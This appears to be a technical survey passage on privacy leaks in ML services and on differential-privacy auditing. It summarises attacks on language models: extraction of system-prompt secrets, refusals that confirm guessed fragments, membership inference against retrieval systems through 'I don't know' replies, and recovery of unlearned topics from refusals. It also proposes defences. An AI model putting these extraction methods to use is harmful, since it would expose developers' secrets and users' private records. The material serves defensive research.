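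Some filters look for attacks in incoming queries. An attacker without access to an image classifier's internals usually has to submit many slightly different versions of one image to find an adversarial example. A filter can therefore store a fingerprint of each query and reject any new query that resembles an earlier one. It has to compare queries across all accounts, because an attacker could otherwise spread the versions over many accounts.

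The same comparison lets outsiders learn what other people have submitted. Debenedetti and colleagues simulated a service with such a detector, had users submit 1,000 small photographs, and then submitted those images again with 1,000 new ones. The detector rejected every resubmitted image and none of the new ones, so an attacker would have had a true-positive rate of 100% and a false-positive rate of 0%. With no errors in 1,000 new images, the real false-positive rate for images like these is probably below 0.3%.

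The attack could fail only if the detector rejected an image that nobody had submitted, and the detector's designers try to make that rare. A better detector is therefore a more reliable source of information about other users. The attacker needs a copy of the image, or something very close to it, which is realistic for a published photograph or a leaked document but not for a picture that only its owner has.

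The attacker can also test each image cleanly only once, because the detector records the attacker's own query. Someone who guesses what another person is about to submit can exploit this by submitting it first, which makes the detector reject the honest user.

Similar detectors try to catch attacks that copy a model by querying it many times. None of those that Debenedetti and colleagues reviewed compared queries across users, so an attacker could avoid them by using several accounts. Comparing queries across users would fix this weakness, but the detectors would then leak information about other users' queries. Some tools for recognising AI-generated text store everything a model has written and look for matches. Anyone with a copy of a text can use such a tool to check whether the model wrote it for somebody else.

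### When "I don't know" reveals a document

Many retrieval-augmented systems reply "I don't know" if they find no relevant documents. If someone who has a document asks about it and gets that reply, it is evidence that the collection doesn't include the document. When the collection holds patients' files, the mere fact that someone's file is in it can be sensitive.

Nguyen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Five Queries Are Enough*, built an attack on this behaviour called MEntA. The attacker writes a few natural-sounding questions about specific facts in the document and asks the system to say so if its sources don't contain the answer. A second model splits each reply into separate claims and checks whether the document supports them. For n questions, the document's score is

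(1/n) · Σ (supported − unsure),

where "supported" is 1 if the document backs at least one claim in the reply, and "unsure" is 1 if the reply says that the system doesn't know. If the document backs four of five replies and the fifth is "I don't know", the score is 0.6. If only one reply has support and the other four are "I don't know", it is −0.6. The attacker answers "member" when the score is above a threshold.

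The attack was tested on three collections of medical and scientific texts, with 1,000 documents that were in the system's database (members) and 1,000 that weren't (non-members). The AUC is the probability that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, so 0.5 means guessing. With five questions per document, the AUC ranged from 0.757 to 0.991, depending on the collection and the language model. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the attack identified between 31% and 91% of the members. With the document search turned off, the same questions gave an AUC close to 0.5, so the information came from the collection.

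The experiments don't show how much "I don't know" contributes on its own. Forbidding that answer would probably not be enough, because a system without the document would have to guess, and the document would rarely support its guesses.

The defences that Nguyen and colleagues tried against their attack had little effect. Adding noise to the system's output lowered the attack's AUC by at most 0.076, from 0.989 to 0.913. Rewording the questions, reordering the search results and instructing the model not to leak its sources usually did even less. Noise worked much better against an older attack that relies on replies of "yes", "no" or "I don't know". On one collection, that attack's AUC fell from 0.915 to 0.543.

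Detecting the questions was also difficult. GPT-4, used as a detector, flagged only 6% of them on two of the collections and 26% on the third. A detector called Mirabel caught 45% to 99%, but it also flagged 52% to 88% of ordinary questions. Mirabel looks for questions unusually close to a single stored document. If a system refused the questions Mirabel flagged, each refusal would suggest that such a document exists.

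### Refusals that react to a secret in the prompt

Developers often give a language model hidden instructions, called a system prompt, which sometimes include passwords or access keys. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, with help from a human researcher, got 296 of them to print the code.

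They also found that a refusal can leak part of the code. They asked three models to repeat a list of random three-character strings. In some requests, one of the strings was the first three characters of the code. They made 20 requests of each kind:

| Model | Refusals without the fragment | Refusals with the fragment | Refusals with its capital letter changed to lower case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 0% | 40% | 15% |
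| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The instructions told the models not to confirm or deny guesses about the code. Two of them confirmed a guess by refusing to repeat it, and MiMo sometimes identified the item it was withholding from the list. Gemini repeated every list, so its behaviour did not reveal which string belonged to the code.

A fragment is much easier to guess than the whole code, since upper-case and lower-case letters and digits give about 240,000 possible three-character strings but about 5 × 10²⁸ possible codes. A refusal rate of 40% is high enough to detect a correct guess, because five requests containing the right fragment would produce at least one refusal about 92% of the time. But Zoppi Serpa and colleagues didn't try to recover a whole code this way. They made only 20 requests of each kind, so the true refusal rate for harmless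 lists could be as high as 14%, which would slow the search.

A refusal can contain the secret itself. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Subjects, Not Authors*, gave nine model configurations a protected value and tasks designed to make them reveal it. The value appeared in the final answer in 52 of 895 trials. In 27 of those, the model quoted the value while declining the request. An evaluation that counted refusals as successes would have missed more than half of the leaks. The problem depends heavily on the model, since most leaks came from a few configurations and three of the nine never leaked.

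### Refusals that show what a model was made to forget

A company that has to remove information from a trained language model can avoid the expense of retraining from scratch by using machine unlearning, which adjusts the finished model. Several unlearning methods train the model to refuse questions about the removed material. But if the model answers most questions about a person and refuses a few, the refusals show what the company wanted to hide.

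*Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (Au, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a medical assistant that has unlearned the link between a patient and HIV treatment. The assistant may never state the link again, but an unusual refusal when an outsider asks about that patient and that treatment reveals it.

Their attacker sees only the model's text and has a set of questions that the company did not remove. The attack has three stages:

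1. Take the names out of those questions, which leaves a list of names and a list of question patterns.
2. Combine names with patterns, put the questions to the model and look for refusals. An adaptive search spends most of its queries on names that keep producing them.
3. Put the suspected name into all the patterns and keep the questions that the model refuses most clearly.

The search has to be adaptive because unlearning often spreads to related questions. A model trained to refuse questions about two linked companies may also refuse questions about one of them and a third company. On a dataset of such pairs, trying every combination identified the right pair in 89% of runs, while the adaptive search found it every time with about a twentieth of the queries.

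Au and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on three language models and three datasets. With one name or pair removed, the search identified it in every run:

| Dataset | Possible questions | Questions asked | Removed questions recovered | Recovered questions that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DUSK | 1,278 | 500 | 86% | 68% |
| PISTOL (pairs of names) | 18,216 | 1,000 | 95% | 66% |
| TOFU | 804,138 | 5,000 | 87% | 58% |

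A language model judged a recovered question correct if it was on the same topic as a removed one, so the attack finds topics rather than exact wording. Between a third and two fifths of the recovered questions were false alarms. The attacker also needs the removed name to appear in the questions the company kept. This is likely for a person with some public information, but a company that removed every mention of someone would be harder to attack.

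The usual tests of unlearning don't detect this problem, because they check whether the model still gives the removed answers. On PISTOL, the outputs of models treated with one of the methods had no overlap with the removed answers, which is a perfect score. Au and colleagues still recovered 96% of the removed questions from these models.

Varying the wording of the refusals is unlikely to help. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes training with a pool of 100 different refusals, so that the model doesn't always refuse in the same words. But the attack detects refusals by their meaning as well as by set phrases, so it should detect most of these too.

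### Timing another customer's refusals

In the cases so far, the attacker receives the refusal. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) showed in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* that an attacker can sometimes detect a refusal sent to another customer without sending the model anything. Cloud companies often rent the graphics processors (GPUs) in one server to different customers. Each GPU has its own memory, but they share the server's main memory.

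The attacker rents one GPU and keeps measuring how long it takes to read its own data from main memory. These reads become slightly slower when a language model on another GPU is writing an answer and moving data to main memory. The slowdown lasts as long as the answer takes, so the attacker can tell the answer's length. If the model's refusals are much shorter than its answers, the attacker can also tell that the model has refused, and therefore that another customer submitted something the model treated as forbidden.

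They report balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on refusals and on answers, so guessing scores 50%:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 95.5% over 44 prompts | none reported |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 65% and 82% | one of three |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | about 50% | two of three |
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | no signal | not applicable |

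The attack failed on Mistral because the model refused only 2 of 22 forbidden requests and answered the others at full length, so there was no difference in time to measure. Llama's refusals were 90 to 120 seconds shorter than its answers, which should have been easy to see. The failures on Qwen and Llama came from noisy measurements, which kept the attacker from working out where one request ended and the next began, as the attack requires.

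The attack also works only under narrow conditions. The model must send data to main memory continuously, as happens when part of it is kept there because it is too large for the GPU. Requests have to be a couple of seconds apart, because the attacker can't separate overlapping ones. Song, Cao and colleagues tested a common production set-up, vLLM with LMCache, and couldn't even tell when the model was active, possibly because its data transfers came in short bursts. For now, the risk is mainly to customers who run large models cheaply on shared servers.

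### What each remedy gives up

A detector that compares a query only with the same user's earlier ones can't reveal anything about other people. But it can't recognise an attacker who uses many accounts, which is why designers compare queries across users. Debenedetti and colleagues see this as a direct conflict between security and privacy. A service that checks its customers' identities can accept the weaker detector more easily than one where anybody can open an account.

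The same principle works well for document search. If the system searches only the documents that the user has permission to read, "I don't know" reveals nothing that the user couldn't look up. But users get no help from documents they aren't allowed to see. The principle doesn't help with memorised training text, because everyone uses the same model and the same filter.

**Uniform responses.** A refusal is safe if it looks the same as what the person would have received anyway. This is hard to achieve, as the filter for memorised text shows. It never visibly refuses, but an attacker who knows what the model should have written notices the difference.

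The closest equivalent in unlearning is LUNAR, a method that makes the model respond to removed questions as it would to questions about things it never knew. Au and colleagues recovered 78% of the removed questions from models treated with LUNAR, compared with 94% and 97% for the other two methods. The LUNAR rate is lower, but still far too high to hide what the company removed.

If the prompt contains a secret, the issuer could apply a rule that doesn't depend on it, such as refusing every request to repeat a list of strings. The refusals would then reveal nothing about the secret, but the issuer would also refuse requests to repeat harmless lists.

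Delaying a refusal until a full answer would have finished hides its length from someone who sees only when the reply arrives. It doesn't stop the attack through shared memory, because that attacker measures data movement in the hardware. To stop it, the model would have to keep moving data for as long as a full answer takes. On the Llama system, that would mean one and a half to two minutes of wasted work for every refusal.

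Song, Cao and colleagues tested a related defence in which the other customer's program always uses the same amount of main memory. When the secret was how much memory the program used, the accuracy of an attacker who adapted to the defence fell from 96% to 47%, which is no better than guessing. But they didn't test the defence against the refusal attack, which measures duration.

A better option is to place customers who don't trust each other on GPUs that use separate memory controllers. On one server, activity on the same controller slowed the attacker's reads by 336 nanoseconds, compared with 0.3 nanoseconds for activity on the other controller. Separating customers this way gives cloud companies less freedom in how they fill their servers, and it's impossible on a machine with only one controller.

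**Keeping secrets out of the model's context.** A model can't reveal a password it never receives, whether it answers or refuses. Zoppi Serpa and colleagues advise developers not to put anything in a system prompt that they wouldn't want users to see. Ordinary software can hold the password and use it for the model.

Lee and Lee compared two ways of protecting sensitive fields in data that a model fetches with a tool. The fields reached the model in all 105 test cases when only the prompt told it to protect them, and in none when a gateway removed them first. However, the gateway removed only the fields it had a rule for. In all seven cases where a sensitive value was somewhere else, such as in a free-text note, the value got through. Removing the data also isn't an option when the model needs it for the task.

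Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that a query detector could add noise to its decisions by picking a random threshold for the number of similar past queries, instead of reacting to the first one. They didn't test this. It would make rejections less common, but a rejection would still prove that somebody had submitted the image. Suppose the detector picks a whole number from 1 to 10 at random and rejects a query if at least that many similar ones came before it. The attacker's query is then rejected one time in ten if another user has submitted the image once, and never if nobody has.

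To avoid giving proof, the detector must sometimes reject queries that match nothing. Differential privacy shows how often. Suppose a match depends on one person's record, the filter should block 90% of matches, and δ is negligible. The definition then requires the filter to block at least this share of everything else:

| ε for one decision | Share of non-matching outputs or queries it must block |
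|---|---|
| 0.5 | 84% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 26% |
| 5 | 0.6% |

The filter is usable only if its privacy guarantee is weak. The figures also cover only one decision, and the privacy loss adds up over repeated decisions. PTR avoids the trade-off between usability and privacy because its test measures how many records would have to change, and this number is large for a stable dataset. A filter could do something similar by blocking only passages that occur in many people's documents. But it would then let through passages that come from one person, which are often the most sensitive.

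### When a leaky filter is worth having

Debenedetti and colleagues argue that removing duplicates from training data can be worthwhile even though the filter leaks, because they consider the privacy risk of leaving duplicates in far greater than the risk of the attack. They don't say the same of filters that block memorised text or compare queries, so each of those needs its own comparison of risks.

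The risk of filtering out memorised text depends largely on whether membership in the training data is secret. If a coding assistant was trained on public code, little harm is done when someone works out which projects it learned from, and the filter makes it less likely to copy code word for word. If the training data includes hospital letters, the filter could confirm that a particular letter was in the data and help someone reconstruct the rest of that letter. In that case, the provider would do better to remove the sensitive text before training and leave it out of the filter as well.

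## Auditing the whole system behind an assurance

Removing near-duplicates from training data reduces memorisation, but it can also make a correct privacy guarantee false for the system as a whole. To demonstrate this on CIFAR-10, Debenedetti and colleagues made 256 altered versions of one target photograph. A common deduplication tool scores the similarity of each pair of images and treats 0.9 or more as a match. Each altered version matched the target but none of the other versions.

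If the target photograph is in the collected data, the tool treats the about 256 versions of it as duplicates and removes them. Otherwise, it keeps them all. The researchers also gave the versions a wrong label and a checkerboard mark, so that a model trained on them would memorise them and an attacker could easily tell whether they had been kept.

They then trained 128 models with DP-SGD, the standard method of private training, which limits how much each record can affect a training step and adds noise. Some models came from data with the target and some from data without it. The attack's success gave a lower bound on the real ε of the whole system:

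| ε stated for the training step | Measured lower bound for the system |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 |
| 1.5 | 17 |
| 3 | 22 |

The proof for DP-SGD still holds. It compares two datasets that differ in one record when training starts, but the two datasets here differed in 256 records after deduplication. For 256 records, a pure guarantee of ε = 1 allows a privacy loss of up to 256, so a measured loss of 7.5 doesn't contradict it. It is a mistake to quote the training step's ε as the guarantee for the data people contributed, before deduplication.

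Other components link people's records in the same way. In federated learning, several parties train a shared model without pooling their data, and a defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of parties whose contributions look alike. Debenedetti and colleagues tested whether a particular party was taking part by joining the training with pictures similar to that party's. If the model failed to learn from their pictures, the party was probably taking part. They guessed correctly in 85% of cases.

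### What preprocessing adds to the privacy loss

An issuer can sometimes calculate the extra loss instead of giving up the preprocessing. Hu, Sanyal and Schölkopf (2024), in *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing*, derive it from two quantities: how many records the preprocessing can change when one person's record changes, and how far it can move each of them. For the Laplace mechanism, under some simplifying assumptions, their formulas give these examples:

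| Preprocessing | Total loss |
|---|---|
| Delete near-duplicates, in groups of up to 10 | 21ε |
| Replace each near-duplicate with its group's average, within a distance of 0.01 | 1.2ε |
| Fill in 1,000 missing values out of 10,000 with the mean | 1.22ε |

Averaging loosens the bound much less than deleting does because it moves each record only slightly. But the figures hold only if no possible dataset has larger groups or more missing values than assumed. In a pattern like the one Debenedetti and colleagues built, adding one record can cause almost the entire dataset to be removed, which makes the bound useless.

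Hu and colleagues suggest refusing to train on such datasets, and use propose-test-release to make that decision privately. They work this out for a method that keeps only the main directions of variation in the data, and say the same approach applies to other kinds of preprocessing.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound

Auditors rearrange the limit that differential privacy sets on membership inference, so that an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) give a lower bound on ε:

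ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

Debenedetti and colleagues also ran a simpler attack on models trained without differential privacy. They added one mislabelled copy of the target image to the training data. If the target was also there, the deduplication tool deleted both images, so a model's failure to learn the wrong label indicated that the target was present. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack identified 98% of members. With a negligible δ, this implies that ε is at least ln(0.98/0.0001), or about 9.2. These models had no stated ε, but any claim below about 9.2 would have been false.

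*Canaries in the Bank* (2026) derives a second bound from the attacker's "not a member" answers in the same experiment. The true-negative rate replaces the TPR and the false-negative rate replaces the FPR, which here gives ln(0.9999/0.02), or 3.9. Both bounds are valid, so the auditor reports the larger one.

**Sampling error.** The auditor estimates the true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) from a limited number of runs. Suppose an attack succeeds in 980 of 1,000 runs with the record and raises no false alarm in 1,000 runs without it. Treating the observed FPR of zero as the true rate would make ε infinite. *Auditing Private Prediction* (Chadha, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) instead uses Clopper–Pearson limits, which are valid for any number of runs. At 95% confidence overall, the TPR in this example is at least 96.9% and the FPR at most 0.37%, so ε is at least 5.6.

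The number of runs also limits what an audit can show. If an attack never makes a mistake, the highest ε that counting can establish is:

| Runs with the record (and as many without) | Highest lower bound on ε |
|---|---|
| 64 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 |
| 37,000 | 9.2 |
| 13 billion | 22 |

The bounds of 7.5, 17 and 22 for the private models must therefore depend on an assumption beyond the counts of outcomes over 128 models, perhaps about how the models' scores are distributed. Debenedetti and colleagues say only that they followed earlier auditing work. If half of the models had the target, a perfect attack would have disproved the stated values of 1 and 1.5 by counting alone, but not the value of 3. The exact size of the larger figures is less certain.

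An auditor who tries several attacks also has more chances to get a lucky result. *Canaries in the Bank* tests five planted records per attack and calculates four bounds for each record. Splitting a 5% chance of error evenly over those 20 bounds leaves 0.25% for each, which makes every bound a little lower.

*Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) defines an audit as a procedure that gives a lower bound at a stated confidence. If the bound is above the issuer's figure, the claim can be rejected at that confidence. If it is below, the claim may be true, or the attack may have been too weak to disprove it.

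### Why a failed attack proves nothing

Debenedetti and colleagues ran several attacks on the same kind of system, which deleted every copy of a duplicated image. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, and leaving sampling error aside, the results were:

| Attack | True-positive rate | Lower bound on ε |
|---|---|---|
| LiRA, no planted images | 2.7% | 5.6 |
| Truth Serum, one planted copy | 79.3% | 9.0 |
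| Truth Serum, several planted copies | 0.0% | none |
| Attack designed for deduplication, one planted copy | 98.0% | 9.2 |

Truth Serum, an earlier attack, plants mislabelled copies of the target to make it easier to detect. If the attacker plants several identical copies, the tool deletes them all whether or not the target is there, so the attacker learns nothing. An auditor who used only that version would have missed an almost perfect leak.

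An audit's result also depends on what the attacker is allowed to do. When Chadha and colleagues audited PATE and three related systems, attackers who could choose the queries learned much more than those who saw only the answers to ordinary queries. An audit report should therefore state who chose the queries and whether the attacker could plant records.

Adding up lower bounds from separate queries doesn't give a valid lower bound on the total privacy loss, because composition only gives an upper limit on that total, and the real total may be smaller. Chadha and colleagues avoid this gap by measuring each query's privacy loss in Rényi DP and converting the total to ε at the end.

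An audit can also overestimate privacy loss. Most audits add or remove records before training, which is difficult in a large production system. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that does not change the training data. After training, it tests whether an attacker can tell the real labels from plausible substitutes, which an earlier version of the model can supply. The measured loss is too low if the attacker is weak, and too high if the substitutes are implausible, because the attacker can then spot them even when the model has leaked nothing. On the two datasets tested, the method gave results similar to those of audits that change the training data.

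### Finding the faulty step

A successful attack on the whole system shows that something is wrong but not where. Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, built a tool that finds the faulty step. It runs the software twice, on two neighbouring datasets:

1. In the first run, it records the input and output of every step that adds noise.
2. In the second run, it replaces the output of each of those steps with the recorded one.
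3. It compares the two runs. The rest of the program has now received identical values, so any other difference means that private data have reached code that should not depend on them.
4. It compares the inputs to each noisy step. If they differ by more than the declared sensitivity, the noise is too small.

In one example, a program counts records, doubles the count and adds Laplace noise calibrated to a sensitivity of 1. One person changes the doubled count by 2, so the real privacy loss is 2ε. The tool reports the faulty step and the size of the error without thousands of runs. The same comparison would reveal the deduplication problem, since the two training sets differ in 256 records rather than one, but only if the auditor thinks to test that pair.

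Cebere and colleagues found 13 privacy violations in 12 open-source libraries. They stopped at the first bug in each implementation, so there may be more. They argue that most violations come from how programmers combine the parts, for example by underestimating sensitivity, rather than from faults in the noise mechanisms. A zero-knowledge proof that the software ran as described wouldn't catch such an error, because the description may be wrong.

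Testing the parts also has limits. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) warns that audits that don't cover the whole system may miss a large class of bugs. An auditor should therefore both attack the finished system to detect a violation and check each step to find its cause.

### Reusing an audit sample

Each result from an audit also reveals something about the records it used. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *AuditLock*, consider a statistical office that wants to release a synthetic version of a confidential file. The office keeps some real records as an audit sample. It trains one model on the synthetic data and another on real data, then compares their average losses on the sample. It certifies the synthetic data for that use if

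|measured gap| + margin ≤ tolerance.

The margin allows for sampling error. With 16,000 audit records and 95% confidence, the basic formula gives a margin of 0.021 for one candidate file and 0.026 for five, because with five, at least one is more likely to look good by luck.

This works only if nobody has adapted the candidates to the sample. A developer who can see the records could submit a model that is right on those records and wrong everywhere else. Hiding the labels doesn't prevent this if the developer can request enough results.

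Suppose the developer knows which people are in the sample but not their labels, which are +1 or −1. Each query assigns a plus or minus sign to every person, multiplies each label by that person's sign, and returns the average. Two queries that differ only in Alice's sign reveal her label. If changing her sign from plus to minus lowers the average, her label is +1. Each reply gives an equation in the n unknown labels, and n replies to queries with random signs almost always determine them all.

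With 400 records, a simple method recovered 64% of the labels on average after 40 queries and 84% after 200. After 400 queries, it recovered every label in every run. A better method, which uses the labels' limited range, needed only about 240.

The developer can then submit a lookup table that gives the right answer for everyone in the sample and one fixed answer for everyone else. Suppose the model trained on real data is wrong in 2% of cases, the margin is 0.02 and the tolerance is 0.05. The lookup table makes no errors on the sample, so the measured gap is 0.02 in its favour, and adding the margin gives 0.04. This is below the tolerance, so the office certifies the table even if it is wrong for 30% of the population.

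Less precise replies can make the labels harder to recover. For 400 records, rounding replies to steps of 0.015 only delayed full recovery to about 280 queries. Rounding to steps of 0.05, or adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.015, prevented it in at least 19 of 20 runs, even with 480 queries. But these tests measured only whether all the labels were recovered, so a developer might still learn many of them. Opoku and Banahene recommend limiting the number of queries and treating a sample as used up after about n/2 full-precision replies.

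### Fixing the rules before opening the sample

Opoku and Banahene's main remedy is to fix the intended use, the candidates, the analyses, the tolerances and the schedule before anyone opens the sample. The office can still permit some changes if it lists them all in advance. Allowing for 100 possible versions of the audit would raise the margin for five candidates from 0.026 to about 0.035.

The rules also include a negative control, a deliberately bad file that the audit must not certify. The office makes it by resampling each column separately, which destroys the relationships between columns. But a control can fail for the wrong reason. In one of their earlier studies, the control's measured gap was 0.049, within the tolerance of 0.075. It failed only because the small sample gave a margin of 0.051, so the result didn't show that the audit could detect bad data. They now recommend requiring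 even the lowest plausible value of the control's gap to exceed the tolerance.

An audit needs "uncertified" as a possible outcome, because a candidate can miss the limit either by being bad or by having too small a sample. In one study with rules fixed in advance, 13 of 24 candidates had a measured gap below the tolerance, but the audit certified only six of them. It didn't show that the other seven were bad, so an office that had to choose between "pass" and "fail" would have misreported them.

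Even they had trouble following these rules. They found that one audit sample had been opened before they fixed the rules for it, so they no longer count its result as a certificate. For the later studies, they recorded the rules in a local log but had it publicly timestamped only after the audits, so outsiders can't verify the order of events. An auditor can avoid this problem by giving a third party a fingerprint of the rules before the audit.

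### When the developer knows where the auditor will look

Even an audit with fixed rules and a fresh sample can change what it measures. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a regulator that checks a system for several kinds of harm, such as false alarms in different groups. The regulator publishes noisy statistics to protect the people in the audit data. It announces how it will divide its fixed privacy budget and its limited capacity to investigate, and the developer then decides where to direct its efforts to reduce harm.

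For each kind of harm j, the regulator chooses a share π_j of its investigations and a privacy budget ε_j. A larger ε_j means less noise and a more informative statistic, which the model expresses as a number α_j between 0 and 1. The product π_j · α_j measures how closely the regulator is watching. The developer minimises

Σ π_j · α_j · (remaining harm j) + cost of the effort.

This objective leaves out how much each harm matters to society, which the regulator expresses as a weight w_j. The regulator wants to reduce the observability gap,

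Σ w_j · (1 − π_j · α_j) · (remaining harm j),

which is large when serious harm remains where the regulator is hardly looking. In Burnat and Davidson's example, three groups start with a harm of 1 each, and harm to group A has three times the weight of the others:

| | Equal attention | More attention to A |
|---|---|---|
| Share of investigations for A, B and C | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
| Privacy budget ε for A, B and C | 1, 1, 1 | 2.4, 0.3, 0.3 |
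| Remaining harm for A, B and C | 0.84, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.69, 0.95, 0.95 |
| Total remaining harm, weighted | 4.19 | 3.97 |
| Observability gap | 3.31 | 2.74 |

Shifting attention to group A reduces the gap by 17%, but the developer does less for groups B and C. Whether that is acceptable depends entirely on the weights.

Burnat and Davidson also prove that the developer's response can widen the gap. If two harms are equally large and the developer spends its whole budget on reducing them, it puts more effort into the one that the regulator watches more closely. This makes the gap larger than an equal split would, provided that the less visible harm counts at least as much in the gap as the other. Outside this special case, the response can widen or narrow the gap.

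They propose an algorithm that predicts the developer's response and adjusts the regulator's plan. In simulations with all but the tightest privacy budget, compared with equal attention, it reduced the gap by 5–14% when all harms had the same weight and by 20–44% when the weights differed. Nobody has tested whether real developers respond this way. The model also assumes the developer can't tamper with the published statistics, so a trusted party has to produce them.

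### A worked review

Suppose a hospital group offers outside clinics a service that analyzes photographs of moles. The group deleted near-duplicates across its whole collection, then trained the service's model on one photograph from each of 40,000 patients, using DP-SGD with ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. It describes the service as "private with ε = 1".

For each photograph, the service returns a label with a confidence score, or abstains by returning ⊥ if the score is below a threshold. The group chose the threshold from ten candidates by measuring accuracy on the same 40,000 patients. Each label comes with a certified radius from randomised smoothing. To stop attackers from searching for adversarial examples, the service refuses any photograph that resembles an earlier upload from any clinic. When the model abstains, the group charges the clinic for a specialist's opinion.

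A reviewer starts by listing the outputs:

| Output | What it depends on | Who sees it | Who gains by shifting it | Which test applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score or ⊥ | Model, submitted photograph, threshold | The clinic | The hospital group, which earns a fee for each ⊥ | Calibration and abstention rate for each patient group, on records the reviewer chose |
| Certified radius | Model, submitted photograph, fresh noise | The clinic | The hospital group, if large radii attract customers; anyone who wants a wrong label to look reliable | Recalculation with corrected rounding; search for changed labels inside the radius; spoofing test outside it |
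| Refusal | Submitted photograph, every clinic's uploads | Any clinic that submits a photograph | Someone who wants to block another clinic's upload by submitting the image first | Change the stored uploads, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the decision changes |

Deduplication links different patients' photographs, so the reviewer attacks the whole process, from collection to the finished model. The attack succeeds in 180 of 200 runs with a planted target and raises four false alarms in 200 runs without one. At 95% confidence, the true positive rate is at least 85.0% and the false positive rate is at most 5.0%, so ε is at least ln(0.850/0.050), or 2.8, and the stated value of 1 is false.

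The reviewer could count the near-duplicates and calculate a corrected ε, but that figure would depend on the private data and would not hold for other datasets. A simpler repair is to look for duplicates only among each patient's photographs and keep one photograph per patient. Adding or removing a patient then changes one training record, so the training step's ε of 1 applies to patients.

After the repair, the reviewer repeats the attack and gets 30 correct detections and 14 false alarms, each in 200 runs. These results don't support any lower bound on ε above zero. They are consistent with ε = 1, but the proof is the reason to believe that figure, because it now covers the data as the group collected them.

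The group chose among the ten thresholds using exact counts from private records, so this choice has no finite ε. The group can instead measure each threshold's accuracy with noise at ε = 0.1 and use Liu and Talwar's method of stopping after a random number of trials. The choice then has an ε of at most 0.3.

An insurer with an account could submit a copy of a customer's photograph and learn from the refusal that a clinic had already had the mole checked. The stated ε does not cover these patients, because their photographs are in the upload log and not in the training data. The group can limit this leak by comparing each upload only with earlier ones from the same clinic, and by checking every clinic's identity to limit attacks from several accounts.

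| Step | Privacy loss as submitted | Privacy loss after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication and training | at least 2.8 | 1 |
| Choice of threshold | no finite ε | 0.3 |
| Scores, abstentions and certificates | 0 | 0 |
| Total for a patient in the training data | no finite ε | 1.3 |
| Refusals, for a patient in another clinic's uploads | no finite ε | 0 |

The scores, abstentions and certificates are post-processing, so they add no privacy loss. The group can advertise ε = 1.3 for each training patient, with a δ of one in a million.

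**What remains uncertified.** The privacy figure doesn't show that the scores are honest, and the group still earns money when the model abstains. Before seeing any results, the reviewer decides to measure the accuracy in each age group to within five percentage points. Only 40 of the test patients are under 30, and for a sample that small, a general bound on averages gives a margin of 21 points. Reaching five points would take about 740 patients. The reviewer records the scores for this age group as uncertified and asks for more test cases.
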